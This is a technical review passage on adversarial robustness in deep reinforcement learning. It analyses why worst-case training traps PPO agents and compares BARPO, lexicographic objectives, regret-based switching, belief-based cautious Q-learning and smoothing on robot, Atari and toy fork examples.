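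These results depend heavily on the softmax setting λ. On Walker2d, the lowest return under attack was 1,098 with λ = 10, 4,303 with λ = 100 and 1,362 with λ = 1,000. At λ = 100, a sample whose loss is 5 higher than another's gets only about 5 percent more weight, and at λ = 1,000 only 0.5 percent. Unless losses differ by much more than that, both settings come close to a plain average, so the threefold difference between their returns probably comes more from chance in training than from the infinity measure. Li and colleagues tried three values of λ for each robot with each of two search methods. In seven of the eight cases, their main results use the value with the highest return under the worst attack, which makes CAR-PPO look somewhat better than a fresh run would.

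### Where worst-case training stops

In December 2025, Li and colleagues compared two ways of training a policy. Ordinary training maximises the clean return, and worst-case training maximises the return under the strongest adversary. In an ISA-MDP the same policy is best for both, so if training always found the best policy, the choice wouldn't matter. With PPO on MuJoCo it mattered a great deal. The returns are again clean, then lowest under six attacks, and the last two columns give the share of clean return that the worst attack removed:

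| Robot | Ordinary training | Worst-case training | Share lost, ordinary | Share lost, worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 97% | 52% |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 93% | 39% |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 104% | 24% |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 158% | 4% |

Worst-case training cut the clean return by 32 percent on Hopper, 55 percent on Walker2d (the paper reports 56), 72 percent on HalfCheetah and 68 percent on Ant, but raised the return under attack on all four. On Humanoid the clean return fell from 5,227 to 551, a loss of 89 percent.

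The worst-case agents seem to have stopped at poor policies. An attack that uses the agent's own value estimates to choose changes meant to harm it instead raised the Hopper agent's return from 2,101 to 3,156. A fairly small change in this agent's behaviour could evidently raise its return a lot, even without an attack.

Li and colleagues prove a limit on how steep the attacked return can remain during worst-case training. Over K steps,

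$$\frac{G_1+G_2+\dots+G_K}{K}\;\le\;4\sigma\sqrt{\Delta L/K}\;+\;C\,\delta$$

G_k is the expected squared slope at step k, so the left side is the average over all steps. On the right, σ measures the noise in the gradient estimates, Δ is the room for improvement at the start, and δ measures how far the training attacker falls short of the strongest one. L and C are constants that depend on how smooth and how curved the problem is. Training four times as long halves the first term, but the second term stays the same unless the attacker improves. A small slope means only that the policy is near a stationary point, which may not be a good one. Ordinary training has a similar guarantee. The proof relies on assumptions that Li and colleagues admit may not strictly hold for deep networks.

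They attribute the different stopping points to the strongest adversary, which barely lowers the value of a robust policy but greatly lowers that of a fragile one. If each policy is a point in a landscape and its return is the height there, the adversary creates deep valleys where policies are fragile. A mediocre robust policy can then be a local peak, because every path to a better policy first goes down into a valley.

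### A trap with two states

Li and colleagues give a small example, with two states and two actions. Call the states Low and High and the actions "push" and "coast":

| State and action | Reward | Chance that the next state is High |
|---|---|---|
| Low, push | −0.45 | 30% |
| Low, coast | −0.10 | 1% |
| High, push | 0.50 | 80% |
| High, coast | 0.50 | 1% |

The discount factor is 0.9, the agent starts in either state with equal probability, and the attacker can show either state as the other. Pushing is best in both states, so the consistency assumption holds. With or without the attacker, always pushing is worth 1.03 on average and always coasting is worth −0.65.

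Suppose ordinary training starts with an agent that always coasts. Pushing in High carries no penalty and keeps the agent there longer, so pushing 10 percent of the time when it sees High raises the return to −0.62. Training then keeps increasing how often the agent pushes in High. Once this exceeds about 78 percent of the time, High is valuable enough that pushing in Low is worthwhile too, and training reaches the best policy.

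With the strongest adversary, the same first step lowers the return to −0.82, because the attacker shows High when the agent is in Low, where pushing is heavily penalized, and shows Low when the agent is in High, where pushing would help. Pushing 10 percent of the time in both states makes the attack harmless, but the return is still only −0.78. Always coasting is therefore a local maximum of the return under attack, and worst-case training stays there.

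The attacker has no effect on agents that push equally often in both states, so these agents form a ridge in the return landscape. Along the ridge, the return falls from −0.65 for an agent that never pushes to about −0.94 for one that pushes 34 percent of the time, then rises to 1.03 as the agent pushes more often. Below 34 percent, an agent improves its return by pushing less, so training moves it back toward never pushing. This fits the report by Li and colleagues that about a third of starting policies in this game end at the poor solution.

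They also blame the shape of the set of robust policies, meaning policies that lose nothing under attack. This set narrows to a single point where the agent pushes 78 percent of the time in both states, and removing that point would cut the set in two. However, this point isn't what traps the agent. An agent on the ridge at 50 percent climbs through it to the best policy, because the low point that separates good outcomes from bad ones is at 34 percent. Their definition of robust also covers the worst policy in the game, which pushes only in Low and is worth −2.09, because no attack can make it worse.

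The example proves that worst-case training can get stuck even when the two goals agree completely, but not that this happened to the robots. In the robot tasks, the best force probably changes with almost any change to the observation, so part of the lost clean return could come from a real conflict between the goals. The paper's pictures of the larger landscape are illustrations, not measurements of the MuJoCo tasks.

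### BARPO: a different attacker during training

Li and colleagues propose to keep the attacker but change its aim. In BARPO (bilevel adversarially robust policy optimisation), the attacker looks for the observation that changes the agent's action probabilities most, whether or not the change lowers the return. The PPO version, BAR-PPO, repeats these steps:

1. The agent plays with unaltered observations, and the method estimates the advantage of each action it took.
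2. For each observation s, a ten-step gradient search with some random noise looks for the permitted ŝ with the largest KL divergence between the action probabilities at s and at ŝ.
3. The method computes PPO's clipped objective using the action's probability at ŝ. This trains the agent to favour good actions even when it sees ŝ.
4. It multiplies this robust term by κ, adds the ordinary PPO loss and updates the network.

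The perturbation radius grows from zero to its full size over the first three quarters of training. In step 2, the comparison version with a return-lowering attacker instead searches for the ŝ that minimises the clipped objective. SA-PPO uses the same kind of ŝ as BAR-PPO but penalises the change in probabilities itself, even when it favours a better action.

The two-state game shows why the new aim can help. An attacker that maximises change always swaps Low and High, unless the agent behaves identically in both. Training then works like ordinary training with the labels exchanged, and reaches the best policy from any start. The swap sometimes even helps the agent, turning the worst policy, worth −2.09, into one that pushes only in High, worth 0.22.

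But an attacker that can help may also hide a fault. Suppose the agent only ever visits frame x, the attacker can show it x or an altered frame x′, and action A is right for both. An agent that plays B on x and A on x′ fails without an attack. Under attack it earns the maximum, because the attacker shows x′ to change the agent's action, and the new action is A. Li and colleagues point out that the best policy also earns the maximum, but it isn't the only policy that does. Mixing in training without an attack removes this false solution, because the agent then also has to do well on x.

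They support the new aim with a theorem about gradient-based attackers that lower the return. Under its conditions, when such an attacker changes the action probabilities, the damage is at least roughly proportional to the KL divergence. The theorem doesn't show that an attacker who maximises the divergence will do much damage. In a state where every action is equally good, that attacker could change the agent's behaviour completely without lowering the return.

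### Does BARPO remove the trade-off?

Li and colleagues tested both attackers with and without ordinary training mixed in. These are the clean returns and the lowest returns under six attacks, with ≈ marking values calculated from the paper's percentages:

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return-lowering attacker | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |
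| Same, plus ordinary training | 3,699 / 1,130 | 4,206 / 2,496 | 4,997 / ≈1,086 | ≈5,389 / 1,185 |
| Change-maximising attacker | 3,675 / 1,037 | 4,287 / 3,473 | 3,619 / 3,337 | 3,647 / 2,659 |
| Same, plus ordinary training (BAR-PPO) | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

For all four robots, changing only the attacker improved returns both with and without an attack, so at least part of the return lost to worst-case training was avoidable. However, Hopper's return under attack improved by only 4 percent.

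Mixing in ordinary training also recovered most of the clean return, even with the original attacker. On HalfCheetah and Ant, the resulting agents matched ordinary PPO when there was no attack but were still weak under the worst attack. The very large drops in clean return therefore come from pure worst-case training. SA-PPO, CAR-PPO and BAR-PPO all include the ordinary loss.

A trade-off remains within BAR-PPO, and κ controls it. On Ant, lowering κ from 1 to 0.1 raised the clean return from 5,024 to 5,596 but cut the lowest return under attack from 2,825 to 439. On HalfCheetah, the same change raised the clean return from 3,843 to 5,133 and cut the lowest return from 3,436 to 749. Adding ordinary training to the change-maximising attacker also reduced the lowest return on Walker2d and HalfCheetah.

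BAR-PPO had a higher worst return than SA-PPO, RADIAL-PPO and WocaR-PPO on every robot. Its lead over the next best was 154 percent on Walker2d, 40 percent on HalfCheetah, 20 percent on Ant and 4 percent on Hopper. On Ant, however, SA-PPO did better by most measures:

| Ant | SA-PPO | BAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5,367 | 5,024 |
| Random noise | 5,217 | 4,979 |
| Attack using the agent's value estimates | 5,012 | 4,777 |
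| Largest change in action | 5,114 | 4,843 |
| Attack using a specially trained value function | 4,396 | 4,171 |
| SA-RL | 4,227 | 3,367 |
| PA-AD | 2,355 | 2,825 |

BAR-PPO ranks above SA-PPO here only because of the PA-AD attack, under which they differ by 470 points, slightly less than two standard errors. Li and colleagues trained 17 agents per method but ran SA-RL and PA-AD only on the median agent, because those attacks take a lot of computation. The worst return usually comes from one of these two attacks, so it is often measured on a single agent.

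On Humanoid, BAR-PPO scored 6,615 without an attack and 6,031 under the worst of four attacks, compared with 6,315 and 5,889 for SA-PPO. These tests didn't include either learned attacker.

BAR-PPO's comparison also leaves out CAR-PPO. The earlier paper's clean and worst returns for CAR-PPO with PGD are both higher than BAR-PPO's on all four robots. The largest gap is 1,679 points, for the worst return on HalfCheetah. The comparison is fairly direct because the two papers report essentially the same results for SA-PPO, although CAR-PPO was tuned more extensively.

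The explanation based on valleys has trouble accounting for this, because CAR-PPO also trains against an attacker that lowers the clipped objective. With λ = 1,000, its loss on HalfCheetah should be close to the one in the table's second row, yet its lowest return under attack was 4,860 instead of about 1,086. The formulas differ in that CAR-PPO's weights already add up to 1 and the printed loss also divides by the batch size, which would make its robust term much weaker. Whatever the reason, training against an attacker that lowers the return doesn't always leave PPO stuck at a poor policy.

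### What carries over to Q-learning

Q-learning with a worst-case target can also fail in the two-state game. If all Q-values start at zero, applying the CAR operator repeatedly leads to a poor fixed point. The agent then prefers to coast when it sees Low and push when it sees High, and the attacker swaps the two observations. The agent's values settle at −2.47 in Low and −1.71 in High, which are the values of the worst policy in the game. Policy-gradient training stops at a better policy, always coasting, which the attacker can't exploit.

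CAR-DQN avoids this fixed point because its targets come from the ordinary Bellman operator, but its loss can fail here as it did with the gold and silver rooms. If training gives each action the same value in Low and High, the agent no longer sees any benefit in reaching High. Coasting then looks better, because its reward is 0.35 higher in Low and the same in High, so the agent learns to always coast.

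In other respects, CAR-DQN resembles BARPO. It searches for the altered frame whose Q-value is furthest from the target, whether or not the change would lower the return, and it keeps the ordinary target. This may partly explain why CAR-DQN lost so little clean return on Atari, but the BARPO experiments all use PPO on simulated robots, so they can't confirm this.

Venkatesh and colleagues' Q-learning method (November 2026) separates the attacker from the learning target in another way. The attacker can change which experience the agent collects, but the Q-values still move toward the ordinary Bellman solution. The agent has to know the perturbation radius, or an upper limit on it, while it learns. Their tests on grids and pole balancing don't show whether the same separation would prevent PPO from getting stuck.

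## What can an agent do where the two goals conflict?

Suppose a delivery robot comes to forks in the road. The left road is correct at half of the forks and the right road at the other half, and a sign shows which. The correct road earns 10, the wrong road earns 0, and a detour that avoids both earns 6. An attacker can make either sign look like the other. As in the game with states L and R, the attacker can hide which action is best, so the consistency assumption fails. The ISA-MDP of Li and colleagues excludes this attacker, so their theorem does not apply.

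At a fork, a robot that follows the sign earns 10 without an attacker and 0 with one, while a robot that takes the detour earns 6 either way. No policy averages more than 6 against the strongest attacker, because the attacker can always show the same sign. The robot then cannot tell the forks apart, so going left or right earns 5 on average.

How much this matters depends on how often the robot meets a fork. Suppose an episode without a fork always earns 10. If 1 percent of episodes contain a fork, following the sign loses an average of 0.10 per episode under attack, and taking the detour loses 0.04 with or without an attack. If half of the episodes contain a fork, the losses are 5 and 2.

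### Setting a limit on lost clean return

Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues (2022), in *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives*, rank the two goals. Clean return J comes first, and the policy may fall short of the best clean return J\* by at most a tolerance τ. Among the policies that meet this limit, they look for the one that loses least when noise T alters its observations:

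$$\min_\pi\; J(\pi)-J(\langle\pi,T\rangle)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi)\ge J^*-\tau$$

Here ⟨π, T⟩ is the agent's behaviour when it applies π to the noisy observations. In practice, training penalises differences between the action probabilities on original and noisy observations. It increases the weight on clean return when that return falls below the limit and reduces the weight when the return is above it. With BARPO, one instead chooses the weight κ and finds out afterwards how much clean return was lost.

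If the underlying algorithm converges to an optimal policy, the ranked version converges to the policy with the smallest penalty within the tolerance. If the algorithm finds only a local optimum, the ranked version is also guaranteed to reach only a local optimum.

In a navigation game with moving obstacles, an ordinary PPO agent scored 0.91 without noise and 0.23 with it. With a tolerance of 1 percent, the ranked version scored 0.91 and 0.77, compared with 0.91 and 0.45 for SA-PPO. In a game with lava, the ranked version scored 0.93 without noise, compared with 0.95 for ordinary PPO. This loss of about 2 percent is twice the tolerance, but smaller than the variation between training runs. The noise was random and of the same kind as in training, so these scores are little evidence of how the agents would perform against the strongest adversary.

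The second goal is also flawed because it measures only the gap between two returns, which is zero for any policy that ignores its observations. Always going left at the fork therefore counts as at least as robust as the detour, although it earns 5 and the detour earns 6. Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tried penalising a change of action only according to how much value it loses. With A2C, another policy-gradient algorithm, this raised the score under noise in the obstacle game from 0.43 to 0.56, but they have not proved that this version converges.

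### Breaking ties between equally robust policies

An agent can instead optimize for the worst case first and use milder conditions only to break ties. Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) do this in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* for an agent that sees the true state but does not know the exact transition probabilities. One policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well under all the permitted probabilities and better under some of them. A policy is best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it. They look for a policy that is both best-effort and optimal in the worst case.

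In their example, one action reaches a rewarding state with probability ξ and another reaches it with probability 2ξ, where ξ ranges from 0 to 0.5. In the worst case, ξ is 0 and both actions have a value of 0, so a standard solver may return either. For every other ξ, the second action is better. At ξ = 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.9, its value is 6.21, compared with 4.50 for the first.

Abate and colleagues prove that a suitable policy exists whenever the uncertainty in each state is independent of that in the others. Their algorithm finds all the policies that are optimal in the worst case, then keeps those with the highest return under the most favourable probabilities. If several remain, it compares how quickly their returns change as the probabilities move between the two extremes. On a grid with 10,000 states and actions listed in random order, a standard solver chose the best-effort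 action in 39 percent of states. A second pass raised this to 100 percent and increased the running time from 54.9 to 61.2 seconds. On the smallest grid, the second pass roughly doubled the running time.

Applying the idea to altered observations would mean comparing policies across permitted attackers instead of permitted probabilities. It would also require fixing the probability of each starting state, because there may be no policy that is best in every state under attack. With finitely many states, actions and observations, a best-effort policy still exists. One example is a policy that, among those with the best worst case, has the highest average return over all deterministic attackers, with each attacker given positive weight. Any policy that strictly dominated it would have an equally good worst case and a higher average, which is impossible.

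The algorithm is harder to apply when an attacker alters the agent's observations. It chooses an action for each state separately, which works because the agent knows what state it is in. Under this attack, each choice applies to every true state that could have produced the observation.

Only the detour has the best worst case at the fork, so there is no tie to break. Tie-breaking would help if there were a second detour that earned 6 under attack and 8 otherwise.

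### Switching between policies during use

A fixed policy has to suit every attacker, including none. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, train several policies and let the agent learn during use which one to rely on. The objective is regret, the reward the agent misses by not having used the best single policy from the start. If the agent uses policy π_t against attacker ν_t in episode t, then over T episodes

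$$\text{Regret}(T)=\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J(\pi,\nu_t)-J(\pi_t,\nu_t)\big]$$

Training starts with one policy. Each round searches for an attacker and a new policy that beats all the existing ones against that attacker by as much as possible, and adds the new policy to the set. During use, the agent picks a policy at random before each episode and shifts probability toward those that have earned more. For K policies, episodes of H steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the expected regret satisfies

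$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}(T)]}{T}\;\le\;2H\sqrt{\frac{K\ln K}{T}}+\text{Gap}$$

The gap is the most that a policy outside the set could gain over the best one inside it, against any attacker. With five policies, the other term in the bound is still 20 percent of the highest possible return after 800 episodes. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the agent identified the best of five policies within 800 episodes, so it learned faster than one would expect from the bound.

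They also prove that no efficient method can always keep regret low when the comparison includes every possible policy. They prove too that in one game with only two states and two actions, getting the gap below 1/4 takes at least 2^H policies for episodes of H steps, which is over a million when H is 20.

The simulated robots were much easier. Three policies were enough for the switching agent to beat the earlier methods under PA-AD on all four robots. On Walker2d, it earned 6,319 without an attack and 5,803 under PA-AD, compared with 4,156 and 2,722 for WocaR-PPO. On HalfCheetah under SA-RL, however, it earned 5,089, less than WocaR-PPO's 5,365.

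Training took about twice as long as for earlier methods. The agent also has to lose some reward to an attacker before it learns to switch, which may be acceptable in a game but not in a car.

### Counting regret for each action

Regret can also guide a single decision. Suppose an observation could come from either of two states. In the first, going left is worth 10 and taking the detour is worth 1. In the second, going left is worth 0 and the detour, the best action there, is worth 1. An agent that maximises its worst case takes the detour, because it is worth 1 in either state. An agent that minimises its largest regret goes left, because left falls short of the best action by at most 1, while the detour can fall short by 9.

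*Regret-Based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes an approximation of regret, called CCER, for value-based and policy-gradient training. It reports better robustness against attackers that look one step ahead and attackers that plan, including some that were new or stronger than those in training.

*On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) adds beliefs about the true state. The agent estimates what the adversary is doing from its observations and uses that estimate to balance risk against reward. At the fork, if the robot thinks the sign is false with probability w, following it has an expected regret of 10w and the detour has a regret of 4, so the robot should follow the sign when w is below 0.4. This gives up less clean return than always assuming the worst, but an attacker could leave the signs alone until the robot trusts them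 and then falsify one.

### Using history to narrow down the true state

The methods so far take the conflict as given, but past observations can sometimes remove it. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024) has the agent keep a belief, which is the set M of true states consistent with everything it has seen and done. Suppose an agent on a line observes position 5 and the attacker can shift observations by at most 1. The agent is at 4, 5 or 6, so after moving one step right it is at 5, 6 or 7. If it observes 5 again, it can only be at 5 or 6.

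The agent then takes the action with the best worst-case value over this set:

$$a=\arg\max_{a}\;\min_{s\in M}\;Q(s,a)$$

If M contains both kinds of fork, going left and going right each have a worst case of 0, so the robot takes the detour. If the robot's earlier observations rule out one kind, it takes the correct road whatever the sign shows.

Sun and Zheng prove a bound on how far a simplified version that leaves out the history can fall below Q\*. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and a radius of 1/255, the bound is about 155 even if transitions are the same from every state and rewards change by at most the distance between states. The highest possible value is 100, so the bound guarantees nothing in this case.

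The experiments are more encouraging. In a continuous grid world where the attacker could shift the observed position by 0.5, the agent scored 163 without an attack and 177 under the PA-AD attack, while an ordinary DQN's score fell from 157 to −36. Both parts of the method mattered. Under the PGD attack, the agent scored 176 with both caution and history, 46 with history alone, and −71 with caution alone.

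Atari screens have too many possible states for such a set, so Sun and Zheng use a diffusion model to generate several plausible clean frames from the altered one. In Pong, with perturbations of up to 15/255, one version of their method scored 19.3 under the PA-AD attack, compared with −20 for SA-DQN. Without an attack, it scored 19.9 instead of 21 in Pong and 28.8 instead of 34 in Freeway. Sun and Zheng conjecture that no fixed policy is best against every type of attack.

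The loss of return without an attack can be much larger. Venkatesh and colleagues tested the cautious rule on a 5 × 5 grid where each step gives a reward of −1, a gold cell gives 10, a bomb gives −10, and the attacker can shift the observed position by one cell. Without an attack, ordinary Q-learning earned 7.35 on average and the cautious agent earned −687. The cautious agent still considered 3.6 cells possible on average, and with a bomb possibly adjacent, it wandered until the 1,000-step limit in 70 percent of episodes. With the same Q-values, the agent usually reached the gold when it took the best action for the observed cell.

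Venkatesh and colleagues then took each agent's lowest return across 21 learned attackers and no attack. The average was −744 for the cautious agents and −969 for ordinary Q-learning. Of the 500 cautious agents, 268 got their lowest return when there was no attacker. They think the attack radius was too large for the small map. On a continuous version of the grid, where the radius was smaller relative to the map, caution reduced the return without an attack only from 4.08 to 3.67 and raised the return under one strong attack from −20.75 to 1.98.

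An attacker can also exploit the belief. On the small grid, the cautious agents averaged −159 against attackers trained without access to the belief and −435 against attackers that could see it. Each cautious decision also took between 2.3 and 34 times as long as an ordinary one. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest using the cautious rule only when the belief is large or the best actions are close in value, but they have not tested this.

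### Voting over noisy copies

Smoothing makes each decision less sensitive to the exact observation. In the method of Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, the agent makes many copies of a frame, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, and passes them through a network trained to remove noise. A DQN picks an action for each copy, and the agent takes the most common choice. If the top action gets a share p₁ of the votes and the runner-up gets p₂, no attacker can change the decision within a radius of

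$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The radius R limits the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. Changing every pixel of an 84 × 84 frame by 1/255 makes this square root about 0.33. With σ = 0.1 and two actions, the top action would need about 99.95 percent of the votes to be safe against that change.

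The median return under attack is also guaranteed to be at least the 16th percentile of the return with noise alone, provided that all the changes in an episode have a combined size (ℓ2 norm) of at most σ. If the changes are equal across an episode of 100 steps, each frame can change by only a tenth of σ.

Earlier smoothed agents added noise only after training, which cut an ordinary DQN's score without an attack to 42 percent of its normal level across Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner. Training a network to remove the noise raised this to 99 percent. Under an attack designed for smoothed agents, with a radius of 0.05 (about 13/255), the agent with this network kept 38 percent, and a smoothed agent built on RADIAL-DQN kept 74 percent. RADIAL-DQN without smoothing kept 21 percent under ordinary PGD at the same radius.

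These averages do not show that the smoothed agent built on an ordinary DQN failed completely in RoadRunner. It scored 47,480 without an attack and 17,740 under ordinary PGD, but 0 under the specialised attack. The method also has to run the networks once for every noisy copy.

Smoothing does not resolve the conflict at the fork. If the Q-values are correct, the detour is never the best action for either sign, so it receives no votes. The attacker can swap the signs completely, and the robot then follows the false one.

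### The same fork in 1 percent and in half of episodes

The table shows the average return per episode without an attack and under the strongest attack. The figures apply if the switching agent has finished learning and half of the forks can be identified from history.

| Approach | Fork in 1% of episodes | Fork in 50% of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the sign | 10.00 / 9.90 | 10.00 / 5.00 |
| Best worst case, with tie-breaking | 9.96 / 9.96 | 8.00 / 8.00 |
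| Ranked goals, 1% limit | 9.96 / 9.96 | 9.90 / 5.15 |
| Switching | 10.00 / 9.96 | 10.00 / 8.00 |
| History and caution | 9.98 / 9.98 | 9.00 / 9.00 |
| Smoothing | 10.00 / 9.90 | 10.00 / 5.00 |

The outcome of ranking the goals changes the most between the two cases. When forks are rare, the robot can always take the detour within the 1 percent limit, although always going left, which earns 9.95, would satisfy its second goal equally well. When forks are common, the same limit lets the robot take the detour at only 5 percent of them. Taking it every time would require a limit of 20 percent.

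Switching seems to give the best clean return, but when forks are rare, the robot has little to learn from. If half of the episodes contain a fork, needless detours lower the return by 2 points per episode on average, and the regret bound for two policies falls to that level after about 140 episodes. If 1 percent of episodes contain a fork, the average loss is 0.04 points, and the bound takes about 347,000 episodes to fall that low.

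Rare forks matter little here only because a wrong turn loses 10 points. If the wrong road led off a cliff and lost the agent 10,000 points, following the sign would lose an average of 100 points per episode under attack, even with forks in only 1 percent of episodes. A limit on lost clean return would still allow the detour, because the detour would reduce clean return by no more than before.

The robot may also be able to avoid forks. Suppose a longer route has no forks and always earns 9.5. If half of the episodes on the usual route contain a fork and history never helps, a cautious robot earns 8 on that route, so it should take the longer one. But ordinary Q-learning gives the usual route a value of 10, which is right only if the robot chooses correctly at every fork. A robot that is cautious only at forks would therefore still take the usual route. To choose the longer one, it also needs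 worst-case values in its learning targets, as in the full method of Sun and Zheng.

So far, training with worst-case targets has helped less than choosing actions cautiously. On the small grid, Venkatesh and colleagues gave two sets of agents the same cautious rule but trained them with different targets. The average return in the worst of the 22 conditions was −744 with worst-case targets and −848 with ordinary ones. On the continuous grid, worst-case targets brought no measurable gain.
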